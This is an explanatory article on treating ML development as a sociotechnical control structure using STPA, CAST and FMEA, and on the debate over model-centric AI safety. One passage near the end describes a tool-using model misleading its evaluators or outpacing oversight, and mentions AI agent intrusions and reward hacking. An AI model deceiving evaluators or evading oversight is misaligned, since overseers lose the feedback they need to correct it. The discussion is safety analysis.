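# The machine learning development process as a sociotechnical control structure

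## Safety treated as a control problem

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behavior comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Different people gather and label the data, train the model, test it, and decide whether to release it to the public. Safety engineers call such a combination of people, organizations, rules and technology a sociotechnical system. They have long analyzed airlines, chemical plants and hospitals this way, and some researchers have now applied the same methods to AI development.

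The safety methods that matter most here focus on who or what keeps a process within safe limits, and on how that person or device finds out whether the process is still within them. Many older methods focus instead on parts that might break. The idea of treating safety as control comes from control engineering, and a refrigerator is a simple example of it.

### One refrigerator, three controllers

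Suppose a hospital ward keeps vaccines in a refrigerator. They must stay between 2 and 8 °C, because warmth weakens them and freezing ruins some of them. A thermostat takes readings from a sensor in the cabinet and switches the compressor on when the air gets too warm and off when it is cool enough.

The thermostat is a controller, the general word for any person, team, organization or program that makes decisions constraining something else. The air in the cabinet is the controlled process, switching the compressor on is a control action, and the sensor reading is feedback. A controller also needs some representation of the thing it controls, which engineers call the process model. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) uses a thermostat as the minimal case, with a process model that holds the current temperature, the target temperature and perhaps a rule or two about how temperatures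 change. An air traffic controller needs a much larger one. A person's process model is what that person believes about the situation.

Process models can be wrong, and much of the theory follows from this. The thermostat responds to the stored reading, not the temperature of the vials. If the sensor sits next to the cold-air vent, the stored reading may be 5 °C while the top shelf is at 9 °C. The compressor then stays off, as the designers intended for a reading of 5 °C.

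A nurse reads the temperature display at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. and records it in a log. The nurse can change the target temperature, move the vaccines to another refrigerator, or quarantine them (mark them as not for use). So the nurse is a controller too, and the controlled process is the whole refrigerator, including the thermostat. A ward manager above the nurse sets the rules on how often to take readings and what to do about a bad one, and receives the log at the end of each month. The manager may never open the refrigerator, but the rules are control actions, the log is feedback, and the manager's belief about whether the ward stores its vaccines properly is a process model.

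A control structure is a diagram of all this, with each controller above the thing it controls. Arrows pointing down stand for control actions, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, warn against two misreadings of such diagrams. The first is to assume that control actions are always followed. An arrow from the manager to the nurse means only that the manager can send rules, and the nurse may not follow them. The second is to assume that anything able to trigger a response is a controller. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react, but has no authority over it and does not manage the airspace. Similarly, a reading of 12 °C prompts the nurse to act, but the refrigerator does not control the nurse.

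### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to see safety as a control problem out of frustration. Leveson recounts that by around 2000 she had watched engineers diligently carry out safety analyses for twenty years without much effect on accidents. She concluded that the fault lay in the analyses' underlying assumption that accidents happen because components fail and that more reliable components therefore make a safer system.

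Her replacement is STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control. Every system has safety constraints, conditions it must satisfy to prevent hazards, and an accident happens when the control structure does not enforce them. Broken parts can still cause accidents, but STAMP's central claim is that an accident can also occur when every component has met its specification.

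NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the standard example. The spacecraft was to descend on its engines and shut them off when sensors in its landing legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also gave off spurious signals when the legs unfolded, well before landing, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its engineers had been told to interpret them, and shut the engines down while the craft was still about 40 meters up. Both the legs and the software met their requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the software's requirements may have omitted the spurious signals because, on paper, the software was not running at that stage of the descent. Its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

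For Leveson, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. Any accident that begins with a bad requirement therefore counts as an accident without component failure, more or less by definition, although the people who wrote the requirements could reasonably be said to have failed here. The distinction still matters in practice because the usual protection against unreliable parts is to install spares, and a spare computer running the same software would have shut the engines off at the same height.

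Unreliable behavior can also be safe. Operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are, strictly speaking, unreliable, but Leveson notes that they have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure was wrong for the circumstances.

Feedback needs as much scrutiny as a system's parts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and in other major accidents, operators sent a command to a valve and received a signal that it had moved when it had not. The designers had chosen to measure the electrical supply to the valve instead of its position, so the operators' process model was wrong.

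The refrigerator can have an accident of this kind. Suppose the hospital's facilities department cuts power to part of the building from eleven at night until three for a scheduled test of the electrical system. The cabinet warms to 14 °C. When the power returns, the thermostat runs the compressor, and by seven the air is back at 5 °C. The nurse records 5 °C and starts the morning's injections with weakened vaccine. This happens even though the thermostat worked, the nurse followed the rules and the electricians kept to their plan.

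### STPA in four steps

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen and does not tell analysts how to apply it, but engineers have built two main procedures on it. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for problems before an accident and CAST to explain an accident that has already happened. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps.

An STPA team begins by naming losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the stakeholders want to avoid, and the stakeholders choose the list. It can include damage to reputation as well as injury. For the refrigerator, two will do:

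- L-1: A patient catches a disease that the vaccine should have prevented.
- L-2: The hospital has to throw away usable stock's worth of vaccine.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavorable enough:

- H-1: Stored vaccine is below 2 °C or above 8 °C [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: Vaccine that has been outside that range is available for injection [L-1].

Neither hazard guarantees a loss, since a patient who receives a weakened dose may never be exposed to the disease. The hospital can influence the temperature of its vaccines, but the presence of measles in town lies outside the system boundary, the line around what the analysts treat as controllable. "The compressor breaks" is a cause of H-1, so it does not belong on the list of hazards. A team that starts from particular causes tends to overlook others. Each hazard can be restated as a safety constraint: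 stored vaccine must stay between 2 and 8 °C, and if it leaves that range, somebody must find out and keep it away from patients.

The team next draws the control structure, which for the refrigerator is the one already described, and works out what feedback each controller needs. It starts with the controller's responsibility, then identifies the process model that responsibility requires and the information that would keep the model accurate. The nurse is responsible for holding back vaccine that has been too warm, and so has to know whether the cabinet was too warm at any time since the last reading. The display shows only the current temperature, so the team has found missing feedback before considering any failure. A recorder that keeps the highest and lowest temperatures since the last check would supply it.

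In the third step, the team asks how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, shown here for the thermostat's action of running the compressor.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The thermostat does not run the compressor while the cabinet air is above 8 °C [H-1] |
| Given | The thermostat runs the compressor while the cabinet air is already below 2 °C [H-1] |
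| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The thermostat starts the compressor an hour after the cabinet air has passed 8 °C [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The thermostat stops the compressor before the air is back below 8 °C after a warm delivery [H-1] |

The last row applies only to actions that have a duration. An order to quarantine a batch has none, so for the nurse the team would instead look at a second action, releasing the batch, and ask what happens if the release comes too early. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. The claim is modest, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that is given can go wrong in its content, timing or duration. Too little or too much cooling falls under "given". Most of the work is in thinking of the right circumstances, and the categories do not ensure that the analyst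 will do so.

In STPA, a statement of an unsafe action has five fixed parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context, and the hazard. For example, the nurse (controller) does not give (type) the quarantine order (action) when the cabinet was above 8 °C during the night (context) [H-2]. The context is necessary because on most mornings the nurse is right not to order a quarantine. It must also describe actual conditions. "When the nurse wrongly believes that the night was uneventful" would be a mistake here because it explains the action, and explanations belong in the final step. The team keeps the statement on its list even if a safeguard already exists, such as a pharmacist who checks the vials a second time. The analysis is based on the worst case, in which the pharmacist is absent.

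Reversing each statement gives a constraint on one controller. For example, the nurse must quarantine the vaccine if the cabinet was above 8 °C during the night, but the nurse cannot currently comply with this constraint.

The fourth step describes loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action could happen. The night of the electrical test is one. Sometimes the controller's decision rule is at fault, as when the manager's instructions mention only the temperature at the time of reading. Often the process model is at fault, and the team then has to explain why. The feedback may be false, like the readings from the badly placed sensor. It may be correct but misread, for example if the nurse sees 9 °C and assumes somebody has just opened the door. It may arrive too late, like a log that reaches the manager at the end of the month. Or there may be no feedback, just as there is no record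 of the night of the test.

Another group of scenarios covers safe decisions that nobody carries out. For example, the nurse orders a quarantine by sticking a note on the shelf, the note falls off, and the next shift uses the vials. The hazard occurs even though there was no unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas want whole stories rather than lists of single factors such as "note lost" or "sensor faulty", because a list hides how several ordinary circumstances combine. The team then derives requirements from the stories. In this hospital, these might be a recording thermometer and a rule that the facilities department warns the wards before it cuts the power.

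### CAST and FMEA

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) applies the same ideas after an accident. The analyst sets out the immediate chain of events, identifies the hazards, and draws the control structure that should have prevented them. They then examine that structure from the physical process upward, asking at each level why the controller's decision made sense at the time, given the feedback available. Suppose the hospital learns in March that it has been injecting weakened vaccine since January. An investigator looking for a root cause would soon settle on the nurse who signed the log. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists the search for a root cause among the common traps, along with hindsight bias, narrow views of human error and a focus on blame. It compares the usual outcome to a game of "whack a mole", in which the organization fixes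 one symptom after another and keeps having the same accident. A CAST analyst would find that the nurse saw 5 °C, the manager saw a complete log, and the facilities department had never heard that there were vaccines on that circuit. The recommendations would then address the connections between these people at least as much as the people themselves.

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is much older and works from the bottom up. A team lists every part of a device, or every step of a procedure, and records how each could fail, the effects and likely causes of each failure, and the checks already in place. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means the existing checks would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. A sensor that slowly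 drifts might score 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection, giving 168. A compressor that burns out with a loud alarm might score 8, 2 and 2, giving 32, so the team deals with the sensor first.

The score helps set priorities, but it is rough. Its factors are ranks, not measurements, and multiplying them can give very different problems the same score. A rare catastrophe rated 10 × 2 × 3 and a nuisance rated 3 × 4 × 5 both score 60. The deeper disagreement is over which problems get onto the list. Leveson and Thomas argue that methods like this assume that accidents come from failing components and that an analyst can study the components one at a time. An attentive FMEA team would probably write "no power" in the row for the electrical supply. It is less clear that any row would lead the team to check the facilities department's calendar or notice that two readings a day cannot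 reveal a warm night.

### The machine learning lifecycle

Leveson draws control structures for whole industries, up through company management and regulators to the legislature. She draws one structure for developing a system and another for operating it, and information has to pass between them. For example, an aircraft manufacturer bases its safety analysis on assumptions about how airlines will fly the plane. It must tell the airlines what those assumptions are, and the airlines must report back how the plane performs. Feedback at the upper levels can be very slow, and a new technical standard can take years.

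Machine learning has the same two halves. Development starts with data preparation, in which people or programs collect examples (text, images, medical records), discard the ones they don't want, and often label what each example shows. In training, a program runs through the examples and adjusts the numbers inside the model, which can number in the billions, until the model's outputs fit the examples well. Nobody writes a specification of the resulting behavior, so developers have to discover it through evaluation. They test the model on examples it did not see in training, and may also have people try to make it misbehave. If the results satisfy whoever has the authority to approve release, the developer builds the model into a product, perhaps with filters and limits on who may use it, and opens it to users.

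Data from operation then returns to development. Users complain, click, correct the model's mistakes and ask for things nobody had tested. The developer stores some of this and uses it to prepare the data for the next version. Data also returns indirectly when people publish what the model wrote for them and a later collection of text from the web includes it, usually without a label identifying its source.

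## The case against judging safety by the model alone

Evaluation mostly gives developers a set of scores. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, and a model's score on it is usually the share it gets right. Fairness scores compare the errors a model makes on different groups of people. Alignment tests look at whether the model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by refusing to help with a nerve agent. Model-centric safety means judging or improving safety through such properties of the trained model alone. Several safety engineers and computer scientists consider it a mistake, and their argument is short:

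1. Safety is a property of a whole system. It emerges from the way people, software, organizations and surroundings interact.
2. Benchmark, fairness and alignment scores measure one component of that system, the trained model.
3. So good scores do not establish that the system is safe.

The third line means only that the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the system is safe. They may still be good evidence, and using a model with terrible scores may still be a bad idea. Most of the disagreement is about a separate question, which is how much weight the scores deserve.

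*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a high score does not show that a model is safe to use. Suppose a model for detecting a disease has a high AUC and, at the setting the clinic uses, flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. In a test set where half the people are sick, nine flags in ten are correct. In a town where one person in a hundred is sick, testing a thousand people produces 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only one flag in twelve is correct. The AUC can be identical in both places because it does not depend on how common the disease is. The harm from false flags also depends on what the clinic does next, since an unnecessary operation is far more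 harmful than a second blood test.

### Leveson's lessons carried over to AI

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has applied Leveson's ideas to AI in several works. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons from her. Two of them, on the limits of event chains and on operator error, mostly concern accidents that happen while a system is in use. The other five are relevant to development.

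High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and Dobbe's example is predictive policing. A police force uses a model to predict crime, and the developers adjust it until a fairness metric shows no bias in the outputs. Officers still decide for themselves how to use the predictions, and they make more arrests in neighborhoods that they already police heavily. Those arrests become training data for the next version and bring the bias back, which nothing inside the model could have prevented. A developer who drew the system boundary wide enough to include the data's source and the officers' habits would at least have seen the feedback loop.

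Training reduces a model's average error, which makes bad outputs rarer without ruling any of them out, and it combines many different dangerous situations into a single number. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US advisory body, explains that learning methods tend to make fewer mistakes on common cases by allowing more on rare ones, and that in safety work the rare cases are often the ones that matter.

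Dobbe instead asks whether whoever is in control has four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, control actions, feedback, and an adequate process model. He finds problems with all four in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after a risk classification system helped select them. The system used inputs it should never have had, contained no safeguards, and did not represent the effects of a false accusation on a family.

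Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents to flawed requirements, and very few to coding errors. Software has no physical limits like those of steel, so designs can grow until nobody understands what the program should do. She calls this the curse of flexibility, and Dobbe regards large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) as an extreme case. He also adopts her view that systems drift toward higher risk, especially under cost pressure, so a pre-release score can go out of date even if the model stays the same. When an organization looks for someone to blame, people stop reporting problems, and it loses that feedback.

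Dobbe does not present any of this as a ready-made replacement for model testing. He concedes that the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to write good process models for them, and that people can apply system safety as irresponsibly as any other method.

### Four cases from outside the laboratory

Lessons from aircraft and chemical plants might not apply to AI. Raji and Dobbe (2024) examined this question in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper first circulated in 2020. They took three problems from a widely cited 2016 list of research problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, and looked for a real incident of each.

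Two of their cases are car crashes. In 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at a phone. The car's software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. Uber's managers could review how test drivers behaved, but they rarely did. The 2016 list misses this, because on it the crash looks like a system learning in public without supervision. In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any moment, but he had come to rely on it too heavily, and the car's check on his attention did not work well.

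In the IBM Watson case, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool for recommending cancer treatments. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it drew on medical guidelines and journal articles. Then the US regulator approved a highly effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four patients were too few to change the system's recommendations. The hospital closed the program before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient. In the fourth case, a public contest improved Netflix's recommendation model, but subscribers sued because the contest had exposed private viewing records.

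Raji and Dobbe conclude that ineffective interactions between people and technology caused most of these failures, and that technical malfunction seldom did. That is a slight overstatement. They write that US accident investigators gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause of the Tempe crash. In a later chapter, Dobbe states more precisely that the investigators named the operator's conduct as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing to it. The investigators also found that the Tesla system could not have identified a truck crossing its path, and a car that detected the truck would probably have braked. Four cases chosen to fit a list are enough to show that a description of the model leaves out a lot of what went wrong, but not that the model mattered little.

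### A large model counted as one component

General-purpose models lack the fairly definite uses of cars and hospital software. In January 2025, 96 experts published the first full International AI Safety Report, a survey of what such models can do and how to manage the risks. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to two definitions in the report's glossary. One defines a system as a model plus components such as interfaces and filters, but leaves out people. The other defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, which in Dobbe's view is only reliability. Facial recognition that works flawlessly can still help someone with bad intentions single out a minority. Pilots can fly safely even when weather forecasts are wrong, because they have live measurements and training for sudden changes.

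Dobbe ends by calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Safety requirements come from a particular use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. This would show only that nobody can yet say whether such a model is safe, not that it is unsafe. In practice, Dobbe suggests only that engineers should build something simpler for many safety-critical settings.

Kroll and colleagues argue that a large model collapses many components and inputs, and a great deal of human discretion, into something that looks like a single part. Their point answers an argument that a defender of model testing could make, that if one model now does what used to take a dozen separate programs, testing the model comes close to testing the system. People decided which text to collect and which to throw out, what training should reward, and which tests would count as passing. Someone who starts from the finished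 model sees none of these decisions, although the people who made them could have chosen differently.

One of their examples is a much smaller model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used patients' health costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It could still have done extremely well on a test of how accurately it predicted costs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but missed it because the error was in their choice of what the model should predict.

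Kroll and colleagues also ask what use a bias benchmark or a security audit is if the company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. In control terms, a score is feedback, and feedback improves safety only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it and that person acts.

Their argument defines an AI system too broadly. They deliberately include incentives, cultural beliefs, and political and economic forces along with the software. This makes the first premise true almost by definition, since hardly any harm could arise outside the system. The definition also gives an analyst little help in deciding where to look first. STPA's narrower boundary, around what the analysts treat as controllable, is more useful for that.

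### Misuse and missing context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached the same conclusion in March 2024 with a different argument. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, is mainly about misuse. A phishing email may contain only a note about an urgent project deadline and a request to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The same problem arises with a factual news summary that someone later puts in a misleading context.

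Wybitul (2025) argues more generally that for most requests in the gray zone between clearly benign and clearly harmful, the same output can be either, depending on who asked for it and why. This argument does not depend on emergence. A model that decides whether to answer is a controller, and it lacks feedback about the person asking. Like the nurse who cannot see what the temperature was overnight, it would not be helped by a better decision rule. Wybitul would bring the missing context into the decision, while Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses where the attack arrives, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

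They limit their claim. Sexual abuse material involving children is harmful however it is used, so training a model to refuse requests for it makes sense. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. They add that red teaming (having people try to make the model misbehave) and alignment have some use.

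### Hazards that travel with the model

Cullen (2024) replied within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepting many of their points but objecting to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. Cullen argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which belongs where takes skill.

Some capabilities are dangerous in nearly every setting where people would want to use them. Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks. It would do little harm on an isolated computer, so context still matters. But most customers will connect it to the internet, and a developer with millions of users should expect some of them to be malicious. STPA analysts assume unfavorable conditions, and for a product this widely available, those conditions are nearly certain to occur.

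On biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the information is already online and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, keeping cells alive and spreading the pathogen. Their answer depends on models giving little help with those parts. That may have been true of the models of early 2024, but it needs to be checked again for each new generation. If a model could talk an amateur through fixing a failing cell culture, their argument about context would still hold, but it would be much less reassuring.

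*Position* (2026), a paper on capability control, proposes hard limits on what a model can be made to do, even by someone trying to get around them. It distinguishes these limits from alignment, which depends more on context and preferences. Developers could impose the limits through the training data, through changes to the model's internals, or through guardrails on inputs, outputs and actions after release. Each method fails in its own way when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. It also lists two unsolved problems. Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses, and a model may be able to assemble a forbidden skill from permitted pieces. Even this proposal, which starts from the model's capabilities, therefore relies partly on controls outside the model.

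### Once the weights are public

A developer who keeps a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on its own servers can log requests, filter inputs and outputs, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the model and run it privately. The downloader can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights therefore removes nearly every arrow, in both directions, between the developer and the model in use on a diagram of the control structure. The developer's main remaining control is over the model's properties at release, so safety depends much more on those properties.

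Narayanan and Kapoor draw almost the opposite conclusion, that open and closed release may not differ much if safety does not depend mainly on the model. Yet they also count monitoring requests as a notable advantage of closed models, and monitoring is the kind of defense outside the model that they recommend. A developer loses more by publishing the weights when such defenses give more protection.

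They would assess each kind of misuse separately by asking how much risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. Working with a larger group, they used this approach and found that the added risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for nonconsensual sexual images. Those findings concern models from before the spring of 2024. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open-weight models now match the capabilities of closed ones within a few months, so assessments like these become outdated quickly.

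The developer's loss of control is also part of the appeal of open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes them as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and as a way of letting criminals use it with nobody controlling access. *Beyond the Binary* and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* both recommend release in tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Release decisions would depend on what the model can do and what safeguards exist in the world at the time.

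### Where model tests fit in a system argument

The critics also need model tests. Kroll and colleagues call good component scores necessary for responsible design but insufficient for safety. This seems to contradict Dobbe's first lesson, that high reliability is not even necessary. The two claims are compatible if designers need to know how unreliable the component is, because they cannot plan the surrounding system around an error rate that nobody has measured. Pilots, for example, can cope with wrong forecasts because everyone in aviation knows that forecasts go wrong and roughly how often.

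The National Academies report describes how engineers estimate the improvement in a component's accuracy from more training data and then set an accuracy target. The target balances the cost of more data against the errors that remain and the cost of handling them elsewhere in the design. The component's score is therefore one input to a decision about the whole system.

The same report makes it harder to rely on the surrounding system for safety instead of the model. For example, a driver-assistance system might be designed only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. An obvious safeguard is a detector that prevents it from operating in any other conditions. But the detector has to recognize fog and failing light, so it probably relies on machine learning too, and it makes its own mistakes. Engineers also cannot fully check the detector before deployment, because its test data may not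 include the unexpected conditions it will encounter. The report's remedy includes redesigning the components themselves so that they keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant for.

### Risk "from AI"

Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, whether these treat AI as a disaster in itself or concern inventions that do not yet exist. They do so mainly because such questions draw attention away from how risk arises when the parts of specific, existing systems interact. Their study of past disasters, including Chernobyl, suggests that people usually knew about the hazard beforehand and did not act on it. They also think that the people most worried about an AI apocalypse have settled on a few technical solutions and ignore work from outside their own circle. This last complaint may be fair, but it does not show that those people are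 wrong about the danger.

The other view has serious support. As Dobbe summarizes it, the International AI Safety Report lists loss of control among the risks from malfunction, alongside bias and unreliability, and draws attention to systems that plan, act and delegate tasks with growing autonomy. Someone who shares that concern can state it in Leveson's terms. STPA is a forward-looking method, so a hazard should not be left out just because it has not yet caused harm. A model that acts through software tools is itself a controller, and its developers need feedback about what it is doing to control it. If the model can mislead its evaluators, or act faster than they can follow, the feedback fails because of a property of the model. The intrusions that AI agents carried out in 2026 make this harder to dismiss as speculation, although they too depended on particular test arrangements at particular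 companies.

The two positions are closer than the word "reject" suggests. Kroll and colleagues object most to framings that distract from real systems. They give no reason to avoid asking what a particular agent could do on a particular company's network and who would notice, since that question is about a real system.

### Common ground and remaining differences

Both sides can accept that a model's score is evidence about one component, and that deciding whether to release the model also requires evidence about its surroundings. The International AI Safety Report refers to system safety methods, though Dobbe complains that its executive summary omits them. The critics want to keep testing models.

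Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the protection to sit outside the model, and they admit that this places a great burden on the rest of society, which has to learn, for example, that a realistic video proves nothing. People who worry about the most dangerous capabilities would rather limit those capabilities in the model itself, even if some legitimate users lose out. What regulators should measure is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor see no meaningful basis for the popular threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, above which a model would come under special rules. But any tiered scheme needs some way to rank models before anyone knows how people will use them.

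Better evidence on how much misuse developers catch by monitoring accounts, compared with how much models stop by refusing, could narrow at least the first of these differences. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found no reliable figures on how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed little about it.

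## Who controls what in the making of an AI system

An analyst who wants to judge more than the trained model needs a diagram of the people and programs around it. Developers usually draw a pipeline, with boxes for data collection, cleaning, training, testing and release, and arrows that show where the data goes. A control structure may contain many of the same boxes, but its arrows show who can constrain whom and who finds out what.

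### From a pipeline to a control structure

A developer may clean a collection of captioned images before training an image generator on it. Google has published how it did this for its Parti model. Filters removed records with sensitive data, non-English text, sexual images, the text accompanying those images, captions that did not match their pictures, and captions made up mostly of numbers. On a pipeline diagram, the images pass through six filters and come out as a training set.

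*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) presents a control structure for this step. At the top, a responsible ML team decides, on ethical and legal grounds, what a dataset may contain, and sets requirements for the product team, which builds the model. The product team designs the filters that act on the data and chooses their thresholds (how confident a filter must be before it discards something).

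The pipeline diagram leaves out the responsible ML team because no data passes through that team. But the team's requirements may arrive after the product team has finished filtering. The training set may then still contain images that the requirements would have ruled out, even though the data went through every step in the right order. The diagram also gives readers little reason to ask whether the responsible ML team ever sees what the filters removed. If it doesn't, its beliefs about the dataset are based on the instructions it gave.

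In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) give a procedure for drawing such a structure. It is part of PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a version of STPA for machine learning that they have revised since its first release. The analyst talks to the people who build and use the system, lists the people, teams and technical parts involved, and writes down what each is responsible for. The analyst then decides which of them constrain which others, which sets their vertical order. After that, the analyst adds the control actions and feedback, with a short note on how each controller decides and what it believes. A first version should have three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five control actions, and analysts can add detail as they learn more.

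PHASE diagrams also have sideways arrows, which show information passing between collaborators without binding anyone. In the diagram for developing a hospital model that predicts infections in newborns, the data scientist is at the top and controls the choice of model, the tuning of its settings, and a simulation of how it would behave over time. A physician advises through a sideways arrow, and so can object if the model seems to rely on the wrong symptoms but cannot stop the work. Some of the loss scenarios for this diagram begin with developers settling the design before they hear from a clinician.

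### The text-to-image study

Rismani, Shelby and their co-authors at Google Research and McGill University wanted to know whether FMEA and STPA, without modification, could reveal social and ethical risks in products built on text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Their case was the work of professional artists, which is not formally safety-critical.

An STPA team normally works inside the company and knows the system well, but these researchers had to collect that knowledge first. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 artists from six countries, including filmmakers, curators and digital artists, all of whom had used such models in their work. (The later PHASE paper counts the three sessions as one workshop.) The first covered how the artists used the models. In the second, a researcher presented a list of known kinds of harm from algorithms before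 leading a discussion of the harms the artists saw, and the list may have influenced some of their answers. The third covered ways to reduce harm.

The team also interviewed eight people from industry for an hour each. Some had built or evaluated text-to-image models, some had written parts of the public demos, and some had managed the release of a demo.

From these conversations the researchers drew up six losses: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They used the same six in three separate analyses, each with its own system boundary, which they call a scope:

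- Data processing starts with the chosen source datasets and ends with a finished training set.
- Model integration covers the way a company combines the image model with a filter for prompts and a filter for finished images to make a public demo.
- Use covers a filmmaker who sketches a storyboard for a client with the help of the demo.

The hazards change with the scope, but the losses do not. For example, one hazard for the demo is "System cannot generate an image," while one for the filmmaker is having no video at all.

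The researchers picked these scopes because they had the most shareable information about them. They left out how a company evaluates models and products and how it designs a model's architecture. The first scope also excludes how the source data was obtained. The lead author applied both methods to each scope, spending 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses. Four of the authors had used FMEA and STPA before, in training or in industry, but none had ten years of experience in safety engineering. The three STPA analyses produced 47 unsafe control actions, including several in which one team informs another too late.

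The resulting structures do not describe any one company. The data processing steps come from Google's public description of Parti, and the researchers made assumptions about how the two teams divide their duties. They also assumed that the demo has exactly two filters, though a real demo may have more. Their interviews had suggested that lawyers are important in data processing because they set privacy and copyright requirements, but the diagram has no box for them.

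Rismani and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept, and its assumptions matter most for the arrow at the top of the diagram. A responsible ML team may be able to block a dataset in some companies but only advise in others, where its arrow should point sideways rather than down. Nobody can settle this from public documents, and much of the later analysis depends on it.

### Drawing the boundary around a process

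PHASE grew out of this study and adds two medical cases. In the Netherlands, hospital researchers built a linear regression model, a fairly simple statistical formula, to warn of infection in preterm infants. The analysts relied mainly on a published article and conversations with the developers. In Canada, researchers are developing an insulin pump whose doses come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. For this case, the lead author met two reinforcement learning researchers regularly over several months. The image generator is the third case, and each case has three boundaries, so PHASE has nine diagrams. These cases happened to need three each, but other systems may need more.

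The nine boundaries enclose processes, such as preparing data or treating a patient, and none encloses only a model, because under STPA a boundary should contain what the analysts treat as controllable. Developers choose the data, the learning algorithm and the measures of success, but the people whom Rismani, Dobbe and Moon consulted consistently reported that they could see and control little of what a model had learned internally. A boundary around the model alone would therefore contain mostly things that nobody on the diagram can control.

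Where analysts draw the boundary also affects which hazards they think of. The worked example in the PHASE guideline is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant in an American court will commit another crime. If the boundary is around the judge's use of the program, one hazard is that the judge misunderstands the prediction. If it is around data preparation, the hazards include a dataset that does not cover some racial groups. If it is around model development, they include developers who do not understand how the model reaches its predictions. All three hazards can lead to an unjust sentence, but different people would have to prevent each one.

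The boundary of an analysis is harder to set for general-purpose products. "Use of the demo" is too vague for an analyst to tell whether anyone inside the boundary could prevent a given hazard. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon therefore set the boundary around making and sharing one particular thing, such as a storyboard. The analyst can then identify who chooses the prompts, who sets the filters and who decides whether to publish. This is a sensible answer to Dobbe's objection that a general-purpose model has no particular use from which safety requirements could follow. It also takes a lot of work, because each further use needs its own analysis and the list of uses is open-ended.

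Separate boundaries could hide hazards that begin in one and end in another. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon reply that control actions and feedback connect the boundaries, so the analyst can still follow a problem across them. That seems right in principle, but in a large company different teams would probably own the diagrams, and somebody would have to be responsible for comparing them.

### Parts that change role

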